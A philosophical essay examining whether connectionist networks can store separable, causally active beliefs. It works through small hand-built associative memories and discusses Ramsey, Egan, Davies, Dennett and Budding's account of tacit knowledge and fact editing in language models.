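In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a concrete network as a counterexample to the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation has no separate location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*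 gives the more general reply that, with sophisticated enough analysis, we can pick out which pieces of stored information are causally relevant, even when storage is highly distributed.

Forster and Saidel concluded that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limitations, and expected the two to develop together where both apply. Saidel had already defended both theories in a dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), arguing that explanations by belief and desire essentially involve learning and that connectionist models are the best models of learning.

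Egan draws a narrower conclusion from the network, that something can be functionally discrete without being discretely realised. This kind of example supports her conclusion better than the sickle-cell gene does, because the gene is discretely realised in its own stretch of chromosome.

### A memory for two facts

A smaller example, which is not Forster and Saidel's, shows how such a thing is possible. Take a network with two input units, two output units, no hidden units and no squashing function. The input pattern is called a key, and the output pattern is the answer. We want the network to store that dogs have fur and that fish have scales. Let the key for dogs be k₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and the key for fish k₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Let the answer "fur" be v₁ = (3, 1) and the answer "scales" v₂ = (1, 2). We set the weights to

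W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Each term is an outer product, the operation Smolensky used to bind fillers to roles. Here the products are weights instead of activations, so they remain when the input changes. The table gives them to two decimal places.

| Connection | From "dogs have fur" | From "fish have scales" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
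| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

The two keys have length 1 and an inner product of 0. When we present the key for dogs, the network computes

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) = v₁ = (3, 1)

which is "fur". The key for fish gives (1, 2), which is "scales". Both answers use all four weights, and both facts contribute to every weight.

To delete the first fact, we subtract v₁k₁ᵀ, the numbers in the table's first column, which changes all four weights. The key for dogs now gives (0, 0), and the key for fish still gives exactly (1, 2). Adding the same numbers back restores the fact. So this memory can lose or gain "dogs have fur" without changing its output for fish, although no unit or weight is dedicated to that fact.

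The inference that Forster and Saidel attacked also fails for this network. When the network answers the question about fish, the dog fact's share of the weights adds 2.12 × 0.71 to the first output and subtracts the same amount, and its effects on the second output also cancel. The dog fact as a whole therefore makes no difference to the answer. Someone might object that the two contributions are both still at work even though they cancel, but they come from the same fact.

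### Overlapping keys

The example works so neatly because the keys are perpendicular. Suppose we keep the key for dogs but change the key for fish to (0.97, −0.26), which has a cosine of 0.5 with it. If we build the weights by the same formula, the question about fish now gets the answer

v₂ + 0.5v₁ = (2.5, 2.5)

This is as far from "fur" as from "scales". If we subtract the dog fact, the answer about fish moves to (1, 2), which is correct, but the key for dogs now gives (0.5, 1), half of "scales". Deleting one fact has changed the answer about another, in this case for the better.

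Training would keep adjusting these weights until both answers were right. We can still delete the first fact cleanly from the trained weights, but we have to subtract v₁d₁ᵀ, where d₁ = (0.30, 1.12) has an inner product of 1 with the key for dogs and 0 with the key for fish. This vector serves the same purpose as the corrected vector for overlapping roles in a tensor product. The closer the keys are, the larger the change we need. With a cosine of 0.99, it is about seven times as large as with perpendicular keys.

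The method can separate facts that share every weight, but not if one fact's key is a weighted sum of the others' keys. With two input units, any third key is a weighted sum of the first two. If both contribute to that sum, no adjustment to the network's weights can change the answer to the first key without also changing the answer to the second or third.

Squashing functions add a further complication, because how much a fact contributes to a unit's output can depend on which other facts the network stores. A fact that adds nothing to the unit's sum still has no effect after squashing. But suppose two facts each add 2 to the sum, and nothing else contributes. The logistic function gives 0.98 with both facts, 0.88 with one and 0.5 with neither. Deleting the first fact therefore lowers the output by 0.10 if the second is still there and by 0.38 if it is not.

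### The same test on Network A

Network A has 16 input units, which sounds like enough for 16 independent keys. But the sentence codes are so alike that they overlap in just the way that prevents clean removal. If we add and subtract the codes digit by digit, we find that

Dogs have fur = Dogs have paws + Cats have fur − Cats have paws

All four sentences were in the training set. The same equation holds for each hidden unit's sum before squashing, whatever the weights and biases are. So changing the weights from the input units, or the hidden units' biases, cannot alter these sums for "Dogs have fur" without also altering them for at least one of the other three sentences. The code for each of the sixteen original sentences is a weighted sum of the codes for others in the set. "Fish have eggs" could be removed from Network B by itself only because its code used two input units that no other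 sentence used.

This result favors Ramsey and colleagues, but it does not prove that "Dogs have fur" cannot be removed. Someone could also change the output weights, and the other outputs can change as long as they stay above .9 or below .1. A network of Network A's size can answer "false" to "Dogs have fur" and correctly classify the other fifteen sentences. One hidden unit could respond to dogs and cats whose property code has at least two pairs of ones, and another to fish whose property code has only one. A third could respond only to "Dogs have fur" and cancel the first, but dedicating a unit to one proposition would be a return to local storage.

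The overlap also helps Network A generalise. It was never trained on "Cats have legs", but the code for that sentence equals the code for "Dogs have legs" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Dogs have fur". Training on those three sentences therefore determined how the hidden units would respond to the fourth. If every sentence had a key perpendicular to all the others, we could remove any of them cleanly, but learning about dogs' legs would not help the network answer a question about cats' legs. A good model of human memory seems to need both some overlap and some separation, because Henry can forget where his car keys are without forgetting anything else, and he also expects a cat he has never met to have legs.

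### Ramsey's rejoinder

Ramsey answered Forster and Saidel in the same year. His main criticism was that nothing in their model is both discrete and distributed, because whatever can act separately in it is not genuinely spread across the network. The rebuilt version of Network A would be open to the same criticism, because the unit that cancels "Dogs have fur" is discrete but local.

The two-fact memory is harder to dismiss in this way. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that the philosopher Tim van Gelder wanted a stronger notion of distribution, based on superposition. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The two-fact memory meets this condition, since the same four weights store both facts, and we can still delete either fact.

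Ramsey could reply that the memory is really local storage. If we described its inputs using axes that run along the two keys, each fact would have its own pair of weights, and we could delete it by setting that pair to zero. We could do this, but if a fact counts as locally stored whenever some mathematical redescription separates it from the rest, then distributed networks contain no separable facts by definition. The 1990 paper's definition has the same consequence, because under it a network is distributed only if nobody can isolate a particular proposition in it. The dispute would then be about how many trained networks are distributed in this strict sense, which we could not tell just from the fact that their weights are shared.

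Forster and Saidel had also challenged the 1990 paper's claims about projectable predicates. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with them on this point, and he offered a revised account of what the paper should have said.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey argued in 2007 that the 1990 argument did not go far enough, because connectionist models of this sort contain no inner representations at all. If he is right, subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ removes something that caused the answer "fur", but not a representation that dogs have fur. Deletion tests cannot decide this question, since they show only what a part of the network does. In the two-fact memory, the keys and answers have their meanings only because we assigned them. Daniel Haybron, whom the encyclopedia names as an opponent of Ramsey on this subject, argued in 2000 that representations can have an explanatory role even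 in radical connectionist models.

### Small examples and typical networks

One could fairly object that the two-fact memory tells us little about large networks that learn from experience, because it is tiny and we set its weights by hand to make a point. Ramsey and colleagues are not in a strong position to make this objection, because their Networks A and B are tiny too. But those networks were trained by back-propagation, so they are somewhat better evidence of what training produces.

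A single network built so that propositions can be removed one at a time refutes the claim that facts stored in the same weights can never be separated, but not the claim that trained networks usually fail to separate them. Ramsey and colleagues needed only a significant class of networks without separable propositions. They had also asked critics to show that a hidden code was likely, and a network built for the purpose shows only that one is possible.

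How well a larger network keeps facts apart depends on how many it stores for its size. If keys are random patterns over n units, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, so deleting one fact barely affects any other. But small overlaps add up. In a memory built like the two-fact one, with answers of similar length, m other facts disturb each answer by about √(m/n) of its length. With 10,000 units, 100 other facts disturb an answer by about a tenth of its length, and 10,000 disturb it by about its full length.

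The patterns in a trained network are also structured. NETtalk, for example, gave similar hidden patterns to letters with similar roles in pronunciation. We should therefore expect isolated facts, such as where Henry left his keys, to be easier to remove without affecting the rest than facts closely related to many others, such as that dogs have fur. If so, a single network might satisfy propositional modularity for only some of what it stores.

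According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the 1990 argument also object that its feed-forward networks lack the power to account even for basic abilities like short-term memory. If they are right, Ramsey and colleagues showed nothing about networks capable of human thought. But the two-fact memory is weaker still, so it cannot show that such networks keep their beliefs separate.

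## Passing activation patterns and lasting beliefs

If a network believes that dogs have fur, some state of it must be that belief. Corbi describes the basic states of connectionist models as patterns of connectivity and patterns of activation. Connectivity lasts until the network learns something new, while activation changes with every input. A belief seems to need features of both, since it can last for years and also has effects at particular moments. Defenders of belief have tried identifying beliefs with each kind of pattern.

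### The belief as an activation pattern

Several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that Network A's belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern in its hidden units when it processes that proposition. Each proposition produces its own pattern, and the network either has a given pattern at a given moment or does not. If so, Network A has discrete belief states, and we miss them if we look only at the weights.

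Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Their example is the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, which their readers have surely held for years, though most had probably not used it that day until they were asked about it. A network has the pattern for a proposition only while it processes that proposition. People also have an enormous number of beliefs at once, even when asleep, as the philosopher William Lycan noted, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

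The brevity of activation patterns seems decisive against treating them as standing beliefs. The fact that a network has only one pattern at a time is a weaker objection, because Smolensky's tensor products show that a single pattern can represent several things at once, so the network isn't limited to one belief. But it is hard to see how one pattern could represent everything a person believes and still change with each new input.

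The proposal has another problem. Network A also produces a pattern for "Cats have gills", which it classifies as false. If the pattern for a proposition were the belief in it, the network would believe that cats have gills even while classifying the proposition as false. The pattern looks more like considering a proposition than believing it. A defender could count as beliefs only the patterns that make the output unit answer "true", but those patterns depend on the output weights. So even a belief in use would not consist of the activation pattern alone.

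### The belief as a disposition

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that long-standing beliefs are dispositions to produce activation patterns. Network A is disposed to produce its pattern for "Dogs have fur" even while it is processing a sentence about fish, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. The disposition lasts as long as the relevant weights and biases do, and a network can have many such dispositions at once. Some critics added that this explains the difference between standing and occurrent belief, since a standing belief would be the disposition and an occurrent belief the pattern itself.

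Ramsey and colleagues agree that these dispositions last, but say that they are "not the right sort of enduring states". Individual efficacy requires that one stored belief can help produce an output while another plays no part. While Network A is answering a question about dogs and fur, it is also disposed to respond in a certain way to "Cats have paws". Ramsey and colleagues see no obvious way to interpret the claim that this other disposition helped produce the answer, or the claim that it did not. They call the dispositions "functionally inseparable" because they all depend on the same distributed store of weights.

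They also point out that when Inspector Clouseau says that the butler did it, he may have just worked it out, or he may be reporting a conclusion he reached some time ago. This distinction is also hard to draw in Network A. Its training sentences included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs". We would say that a person with this history remembered the fact about dogs and inferred the one about cats. Network A computes its answer about each sentence in a single pass from the input units to the output unit, and nothing in either pass marks the answer as remembered or inferred.

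### Whether shared weights prevent separate action

Two dispositions can share a physical basis and still operate separately. Copper conducts both heat and electricity mainly through its free electrons. When a copper pan heats up on a gas flame, its disposition to conduct heat is at work, but its disposition to conduct electricity is not. The two are harder to alter separately, because impurities that make copper a worse conductor of electricity generally make it a worse conductor of heat too.

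So losing one disposition without the other is different from using one without the other. Whether a network can lose a single disposition depends on its weights, as the two-fact memory and Network A illustrate. The bases of the dispositions in Network A also overlap only partly. The response to "Fish have scales" depends on 33 weights and biases and the response to "Dogs have fur" depends on 41, but only 17 are shared.

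Network A can easily use one disposition without the other, since "Dogs have fur" triggers only the disposition for that sentence. But common sense also expects a belief to help someone reach conclusions about other things. In Network A, only the code for "Cats have paws" can trigger the disposition to produce that sentence's pattern, and the code has to come from outside. So on the dispositional account, it makes sense to ask whether this disposition played a role when the network answered a question about dogs, but the answer is always no. This doesn't help the defender of belief, because a state that can never contribute to any other conclusion is not much like a belief.

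The fault may lie in the network's one-way design rather than in its shared weights. Suppose we build a network of eight units whose outputs become their own next inputs, with no squashing function. We give it six patterns, for kangaroo (k), marsupial (m), pouch (p), penguin (g), bird (b) and feathers (f). In each pattern, every unit has the value 1/√8 or −1/√8, and we choose the signs so that all six patterns are perpendicular. Then we set the weights to

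W = mkᵀ + pmᵀ + bgᵀ + fbᵀ

The four terms store that kangaroos are marsupials, that marsupials have pouches, that penguins are birds and that birds have feathers. Each term adds or subtracts 1/8 at every one of the 64 weights. If we start the network in the kangaroo pattern, it computes

Wk = m, and then Wm = p

The network's activation goes from the kangaroo pattern to the marsupial pattern to the pouch pattern, and the bird pattern never occurs. The network uses its information that kangaroos are marsupials but not its information that penguins are birds, even though the same weights store both. Someone watching the activation patterns could tell which information the network is using.

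This network is a counterexample to the inference that beliefs with a shared basis must be functionally inseparable. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* attacks the same inference with a different model. But we built our network by hand and made its patterns perpendicular, and its steps from one concept to the next are only a crude stand-in for beliefs. In a trained network, the patterns for kangaroo and penguin would probably overlap, since both are animals. If they had a cosine of 0.25 and everything else stayed the same, our network would go from kangaroo to marsupial plus a quarter of bird, and then to pouch plus a quarter of feathers. The information about penguins would then play a small part in a conclusion about kangaroos.

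Common sense has no obvious place for a belief that is a quarter active. Corbi might not see this as a problem, because he denies that common sense treats beliefs as wholly discrete and says they have only "a certain degree of discreteness". He also describes networks that settle into whichever state best satisfies the constraints among their units. Such a network might suppress the partial activation before it affected anything else.

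### Egan's separate accounts of standing and occurrent belief

Egan thinks the 1990 replies seem to require a single account of standing and occurrent belief, and she sees no reason to accept that requirement. She suggests explaining standing beliefs by the network's learning history and connection strengths, and occurrent beliefs by the current activation pattern of its hidden units. If she is right, activation patterns do not need to last, because they only have to explain beliefs in use.

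She adds that symbolic theories are unlikely to give a uniform account either. You have probably never thought about whether 4,816 is greater than 39, but you would probably say that you already believed it. You could say the same about 4,817, 4,818 and so on, and no finite memory could store a separate sentence for each. Symbolic theorists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the system stores as explicit sentences, from derived beliefs, which it is only disposed to produce. For example, the system might store the rule that, of two whole numbers, the one with more digits is greater. It could then work out that 4,816 is greater than 39 whenever it needed to.

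People do not already believe everything they could derive. For example, anyone who can do long division could check that 7,919 is prime by dividing it by the 23 primes below 89, but hardly anyone believes it before checking. A symbolic theorist therefore has to say how easy a derivation must be for its conclusion to count as a belief, and it is not clear where to draw the line.

Egan goes further and classifies standing beliefs in general as derived. Since symbolic theorists have not explained how a derived belief comes to play a role in a mental process, she concludes that they have no account of standing belief. This seems too strong. Henry could not derive the location of his car keys from general knowledge, so symbolic theorists would naturally hold that he stores it as a sentence, even when he is not using it. A semantic network also keeps its node for "Cats have paws" while it answers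 other questions. Egan's point applies better to beliefs like the one about 4,816.

Even for those beliefs, a symbolic theorist can answer the question that Ramsey and colleagues ask about Network A. A program can derive the sentence "4,816 is greater than 39" and write it in its working memory, where it can affect the next step. If the program never derives the sentence, the belief was not used. So a symbolic theorist can treat derived beliefs as dispositions and still tell when one was used. The fact that symbolic theories also rely on dispositions does not give Network A an equivalent way to tell. A network with feedback might have one, since the pattern for a stored proposition could occur during processing without anyone supplying that proposition as input.

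Some defenders of inner representations also doubt that all stored beliefs are alike. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) argues against treating beliefs as dispositions and says that people store them in diverse formats. That would support Egan's objection to uniformity but not her dispositional treatment of standing beliefs.

### Belief as a broader set of dispositions

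When philosophers call belief a disposition, they usually mean something much broader than the disposition to produce a certain activation pattern. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as people with that belief characteristically do. The believer will tend to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to be surprised if she finds none there.

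Network A has hardly any of these dispositions because it can only classify sentences. But a more capable system with distributed storage could have them, whatever activation patterns it used. On Schwitzgebel's account, therefore, the 1990 argument does not rule out standing beliefs, unless common sense also requires each belief to be a separate cause.

Owens (2014) argues that we can give causal explanations that cite dispositions without picking out particular internal states with their own causal roles. On this view, someone can have gone to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, even if no separate part of her brain corresponds to that belief. But Owens also thinks that attributing beliefs to a person describes her dispositions as a whole, not a separate set for each belief. This makes it harder to say that one belief explains an action and another played no part in it.

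### How a stored belief comes to be used

Stich remarks that a belief Clouseau was not using might have been "recovered from long term memory and pressed into service". Both symbolic and connectionist theorists must explain how this happens. The symbolic theorist has to explain how the mind finds the right sentence among a very large number without checking them all. Fodor himself stressed this difficulty, holding that anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe next. According to Stich, attempts to model this with symbols have all run into trouble.

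Clark saw an opportunity for connectionists here, because networks are good at satisfying many constraints at once, and the time they take does not grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Stich thought Clark had made some strong points against Fodor. But this advantage is a problem for someone who also wants to show that networks satisfy propositional modularity, because if a network reaches its conclusions by using everything it has stored at once, none of its beliefs is idle.

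A connectionist who identifies standing beliefs with dispositions has to explain what triggers the right disposition. In the kangaroo network, we arranged for the marsupial pattern to follow the kangaroo pattern. A detective thinking about a butler may recall that a hotel is closed without anyone having arranged that connection, and the same thoughts could have led him to many other things he knows about butlers and hotels.

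The dispositional account fits absent-mindedness well. While Henry searches the bedroom, he may still be disposed to say "in the refrigerator" if someone asks him where the keys are. His search has not triggered this disposition. The account must also explain why looking for the keys is usually enough to make someone remember where they are.

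## Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Network A contains no symbol for the proposition that dogs have fur, but it outputs "true" when given that sentence. If it has the information, it must have it in some way other than containing a sentence or a node. This raises the question of whether having information in that way is anything like having a belief.

### A sum, its consequence and a calculator

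In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) sets out Dennett's definitions and develops the account of tacit representation, which Dennett had only sketched. A system explicitly represents something if it contains a physical object with that meaning and can interpret and use the object. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. A tacit representation is whatever part of a system's construction gives it a certain ability, and the system does not read it or look it up.

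Suppose someone writes "17 + 25 = 42" in a notebook. The notebook explicitly represents that sum for anyone who can read it. It follows that 42 − 25 = 17, but nobody has written that down, so the notebook represents it only implicitly. A pocket calculator, Dennett's own example, also gives 42 when we key in 17 + 25. As he describes it, the calculator explicitly represents only the question, the answer and some interim results. It contains no entry for that sum and no statement of the rules of arithmetic. The engineers arranged its circuits to add, so the calculator tacitly represents how to add.

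Like the calculator, Network A stores nothing explicitly. The only sentences in it are the codes that arrive at the input units. Since implicit representations have to follow from explicit ones, it stores nothing implicitly either. If Network A has stored the information that dogs have fur, it has done so tacitly.

Someone might doubt that tacit representations are really representations. A stone arch conforms to the laws of statics, and its builder may have used those laws to design it, but we would not say that the arch represents them. Spitzer responds with an account by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. On this account, the arch doesn't represent the laws of statics, because its function is to hold up a load. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuitry does represent how to do arithmetic,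 because its designers gave it the function of carrying that information. But we could also say that its function is just to produce correct answers, which would make it more like the arch than like the notebook.

Spitzer's defence also creates a problem for anyone who wants to find beliefs in Network A. She holds that systems represent facts explicitly or implicitly, and represent only know-how tacitly. On her view, Network A might know how to classify sentences about dogs without representing the fact that dogs have fur.

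### How readily a system can use information

Dennett defines implicit representation so broadly that anyone who writes down the axioms of a theory implicitly represents all of its theorems, including those that nobody will ever prove. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) proposed a different test, based on how readily a system can use the information. By this test, information is explicit if the system can get at it in constant time, meaning that the work does not grow with the amount the system has to search or process. He thought that ordinary intuitions about explicitness were inconsistent because some concern the structure of a symbol and others concern the process that uses it.

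The numeral 4,816 illustrates the difference. It contains no symbol meaning "even", but a reader can tell from the last digit that the number is even, however long the numeral is. The number is also divisible by 7, but to find that out the reader has to work through the digits, which would take more work with a longer numeral. By contrast, a sentence in a heap of unsorted papers is as plainly written as any other, but it takes longer to find in a larger heap.

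| Case | Dennett's definitions | Kirsh's test |
|---|---|---|
| "17 + 25 = 42" in a notebook | Explicit | Explicit if the reader can go straight to it |
| 42 − 25 = 17, which follows from it | Implicit | Close to explicit, since the derivation is one short step |
| The calculator's circuitry | Tacit representation of how to add | Answers are available in a limited number of steps; the rules of addition are not available to the calculator at all |

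Network A does surprisingly well on this test. It classifies every sentence in the same number of steps, so all its answers are available in constant time, even those about sentences it was not trained on. But quick access does not make the stored information separable, since a network could answer every question immediately and still be unable to lose one answer without losing others. Network A also cannot use its answers for anything else.

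*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) combines the two kinds of intuition by keeping a requirement on structure and treating explicitness as a matter of degree. This account would probably count against Network A, but it would also mean that there need not be a sharp line between information a system has explicitly and information it doesn't.

### A lookup table and a carrying circuit

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), the philosopher Martin Davies addressed when a system knows a general rule that is not stated anywhere in it. He wanted an account of tacit knowledge that required more than behavior that conforms to the rule, but less than an explicit statement of it. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains Davies's answer in detail and uses it as a starting point.

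Conformity to a rule is too easy to achieve, because the same behavior can fit several rules. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behavior may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils. W. V. Quine had raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. If several sets of rules fit what speakers say, and the speakers cannot state any of them, it is hard to see why one set rather than another counts as guiding them.

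Davies answers that a system tacitly knows a generalisation if the generalisation's instances have a common causal explanation within the system, so that a single component is involved in all of them.

Suppose two devices add single-digit numbers. One has a table of 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. The other has an adding circuit, including a part that carries the one when a sum reaches ten. Both give the right answer for every pair, so we can't tell them apart by their answers, but we can by interfering with them. If we disable the carrying part of the circuit, the 45 sums that come to ten or more all go wrong, so that 7 + 5 gives 2 and 9 + 9 gives 8, while the other 55 remain correct. If we change the table's entry for 7 + 5, only that answer changes, and 5 + 7 still gives 12. On Davies's account, the device with the circuit tacitly knows the rule for carrying, while the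 device with the table only conforms to it.

The table is a better place to find separate beliefs about particular sums, because each entry is an explicit representation that we can erase or leave unused without affecting the rest, whereas the carrying circuit is equally involved in all 45 sums. A device has tacit knowledge of a rule because it uses the same circuit for all the rule's instances, and this is also a reason to deny that it stores those instances separately.

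Davies added two further conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, and the inputs that engage a common component must share some physical property that makes them engage it. He called this property syntactic structure, although it need not involve grammar. He argued that networks with distributed representations lack it. In such a network, the pattern for coffee may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share no property that would make them engage the same component. Stich reports from Clark's book that Jeffrey Elman's word-predicting network goes further and gives each occurrence of a word its own internal representation.

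Network A has some of the structure that Davies wanted, because every sentence about dogs activates input units 7 and 8. But Davies's test needs several transitions that might have a common cause, and there is only one way to present "Dogs have fur" to the network. The test can therefore show whether Network A tacitly knows a pattern that runs through several sentences, but not whether it tacitly knows that dogs have fur.

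### Concepts and common mechanisms

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies (1991) used a similar idea to argue that connectionism conflicts with the ordinary view of people as thinkers. On that view, people have concepts and use them in inferences. For example, someone with the concept of a dog can infer that Rex is an animal from the thought that Rex is a dog, and can do the same for Fido. Davies claimed that the many uses of a concept must "implicate a common mechanism" (quoted by Stich).

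If that is right, thoughts about dogs must share something that engages the mechanism. Davies took this to support the language of thought hypothesis, that thoughts are inner sentences with recurring parts. Some connectionist models seem to have neither the recurring parts nor the common mechanism. Stich notes that if the best models of human thought are like this, it seems to follow that there are no concepts, or at least that nobody ever grasps one.

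This argument is about the parts of thoughts, while Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument is about whole beliefs, and a mind could meet the requirements of one and not the other. A memory that stored "Rex is an animal" and "Fido is an animal" as two unrelated items would have a separate state for each belief, but no common mechanism for inferring that Rex is an animal from the thought that Rex is a dog, and likewise for Fido.

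Clark replied that common sense requires no such mechanism. He thought people treat having a concept as having a collection of skills. These skills might depend on quite different processes and seem to belong together only because of our interests. This is plausible for skills of different kinds. Someone who could no longer recognise dogs by their bark would still have the concept of a dog, even if that skill used a separate part of the brain.

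It is less plausible for many instances of the same inference. Suppose someone had memorised that Rex is an animal, that Fido is an animal, and so on for every dog he would ever meet, without connecting any of this with their being dogs. He would never give a wrong answer, but we might well doubt that he had the concept. Clark excluded the lookup-table robot from the believers on other grounds, but requiring common mechanisms, at least for inferences of the same form, would explain more directly what is wrong with the robot.

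### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding argues that today's language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, even though Davies denied that connectionist networks have it. She considers transformers, whose inputs and outputs are words and so have conventional meanings. She weakens the condition of syntactic structure so that transformers can meet it. Inputs with similar meanings do not have to share an identical property, as long as the model gives them nearby positions in its vector space and so tends to process them alike. She attributes these positions to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector.

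Budding relies on a study of GPT-J. In models of this kind, the embedding layer gives a token (a word or piece of a word) the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust that vector to its context. So two prompts that contain the same token for "coffee" share an identical property at the input, as Davies required. Budding needs the weaker condition for prompts that express the same thing in different words. But as with NETtalk's clusters, nearness between vectors does not guarantee that the network treats them similarly.

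Her evidence for common causes therefore comes mainly from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited single facts in a model by changing its weights. The generalisation she has in mind covers only the ways of prompting a model to say where the Eiffel Tower is. A model that had memorised each prompt separately would resemble the table of sums, because changing its answer to one prompt would not change its answers to the others. Meng and colleagues found that most edits also changed the answers to paraphrased prompts, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding concludes that the part they edited, a module in the middle layers, works as a kind of common cause. She also cites work by Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) suggesting that such modules store keys and values, much as the two-fact memory did.

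Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise and some affected unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units serve several purposes. She also reports that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit a fact about as well in other places as in the place where Meng's method had located it. This is a serious difficulty, because an edit could override an answer at a later stage of processing without changing whatever had produced it. An edit that changes all the answers together would therefore not prove that they had a common cause before the edit. Budding adds that a fact might be spread over several layers, and that the study covers only an early model, though she thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from newer ones.

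Knowledge now described as tacit may also turn out to be explicit. Budding suggests that if researchers can find a rule in a network and say what it means, the network has the rule explicitly in one sense, even if reading it requires special tools. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument.

### Whether the word "representation" explains anything

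Stich complained in 1994 that connectionists kept making claims about representation without saying what they meant by the word. He reported that Ramsey thought this was no accident. Ramsey's then-forthcoming *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* argued that the notion plays no real explanatory role in connectionist theories. Stich did not know whether Ramsey was right.

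Ramsey worries that connectionists may have kept the term "representation" from symbolic theories out of habit, much as Copernicus kept the sphere of the fixed stars from Ptolemy's astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the sphere carried the stars around the Earth every day. In Copernicus's, it stood still, and the stars only seemed to move because the Earth turned. An engineer can explain every answer a calculator gives by describing its circuits, and it is not obvious what we learn by adding that the circuits represent how to add.

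Ramsey could accept everything Budding claims about common causes. Budding, like Davies, requires only that these causes match patterns of meaning in the inputs and outputs, not that they have meanings of their own. So tacit knowledge in this sense does not show that anything inside the network is semantically interpretable, which propositional modularity requires.

Budding's examples also suggest a reply to Ramsey. After the model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. It would be hard to predict this just from knowing which weights had changed, but someone who took the edit to mean that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin might have predicted it. Ramsey could say that this describes the model's new behavior, not the part that changed. But if changing one component reliably has the effects we would expect from a change of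 belief, we have some reason to say that the component carries the content.

### From knowing a rule to believing a fact

Tacit knowledge of the rule for carrying could not be a belief that 7 + 5 = 12. A device that loses the rule loses the ability to do 45 sums at once, and when it uses the rule for one sum, only the input digits distinguish that sum from the other 44. The same would be true of Network A if it learned only the rule about pairs of ones.

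A distinction drawn in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* gives a further reason not to identify such rules with beliefs. The paper distinguishes representations that aim at truth from rules or instructions that a system follows to reach a useful state. A broken carrying circuit makes a calculator give false answers, but the circuit is not itself false in the way that the belief that 7 + 5 = 2 is.

Budding's case is more promising because the common cause covers only different ways of asking about one fact. If a model had such a component for each fact, it could lose one fact and keep the rest, and the component for a fact about the Eiffel Tower could be inactive while the model answered a question about the Brandenburg Gate. The model would have much of what Ramsey and colleagues said their networks lacked. Propositional modularity also requires each component to be a cause. *Knowledge of Rules,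 Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, a reply to Davies, suggests that implicit rules might be psychologically real without being causes, but a belief that was real only in this sense would not meet the requirement.

Even a separate and causally active component might not be a belief. Budding notes, citing Gareth Evans and Davies, that people use tacit knowledge mostly for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, while they can use a belief for almost anything, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, can use the belief to book a train, turn down a hotel in Lyon or correct a child's drawing of London. To show that a component was this belief, researchers would have to find it active in tasks like these, where nobody had asked where the tower is, and inactive in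 tasks where the tower's location didn't matter.

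## Acting on one reason rather than another

According to common sense, a person can have a belief that is enough to lead them to a conclusion, yet reach that conclusion without using the belief. The 1990 argument depends on this possibility more than on anything else.

### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes that she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes that he will be there. Either desire might be enough to take her in. According to Ramsey and colleagues, people ordinarily assume that either desire, or both, may have caused the trip, and that it takes an investigation to find out which. Suppose it was only the desire to talk to the assistant. The desire to send e-mail then played no part, but it might have taken Alice to the office anyway if she had not wanted to talk to him.

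The other example concerns an inference. The butler has told Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known for a long time that the hotel was closed but not used that knowledge in this inference.

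In the 1960s, Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson thought the difference between merely having a reason and acting on it had to be causal.

Even in ordinary life, it can be hard to tell which reason someone acted on. Suppose Alice hears on the way that her assistant has gone home. If she turns back, the desire to send e-mail was probably not what moved her. If she keeps going, that desire may have been moving her all along, or it may have taken over when she heard the news. We could ask her, but the reasons people give may not be the ones they acted on. Her second desire makes her reason harder to identify, but this doesn't suggest that there is no fact about what her reason was.

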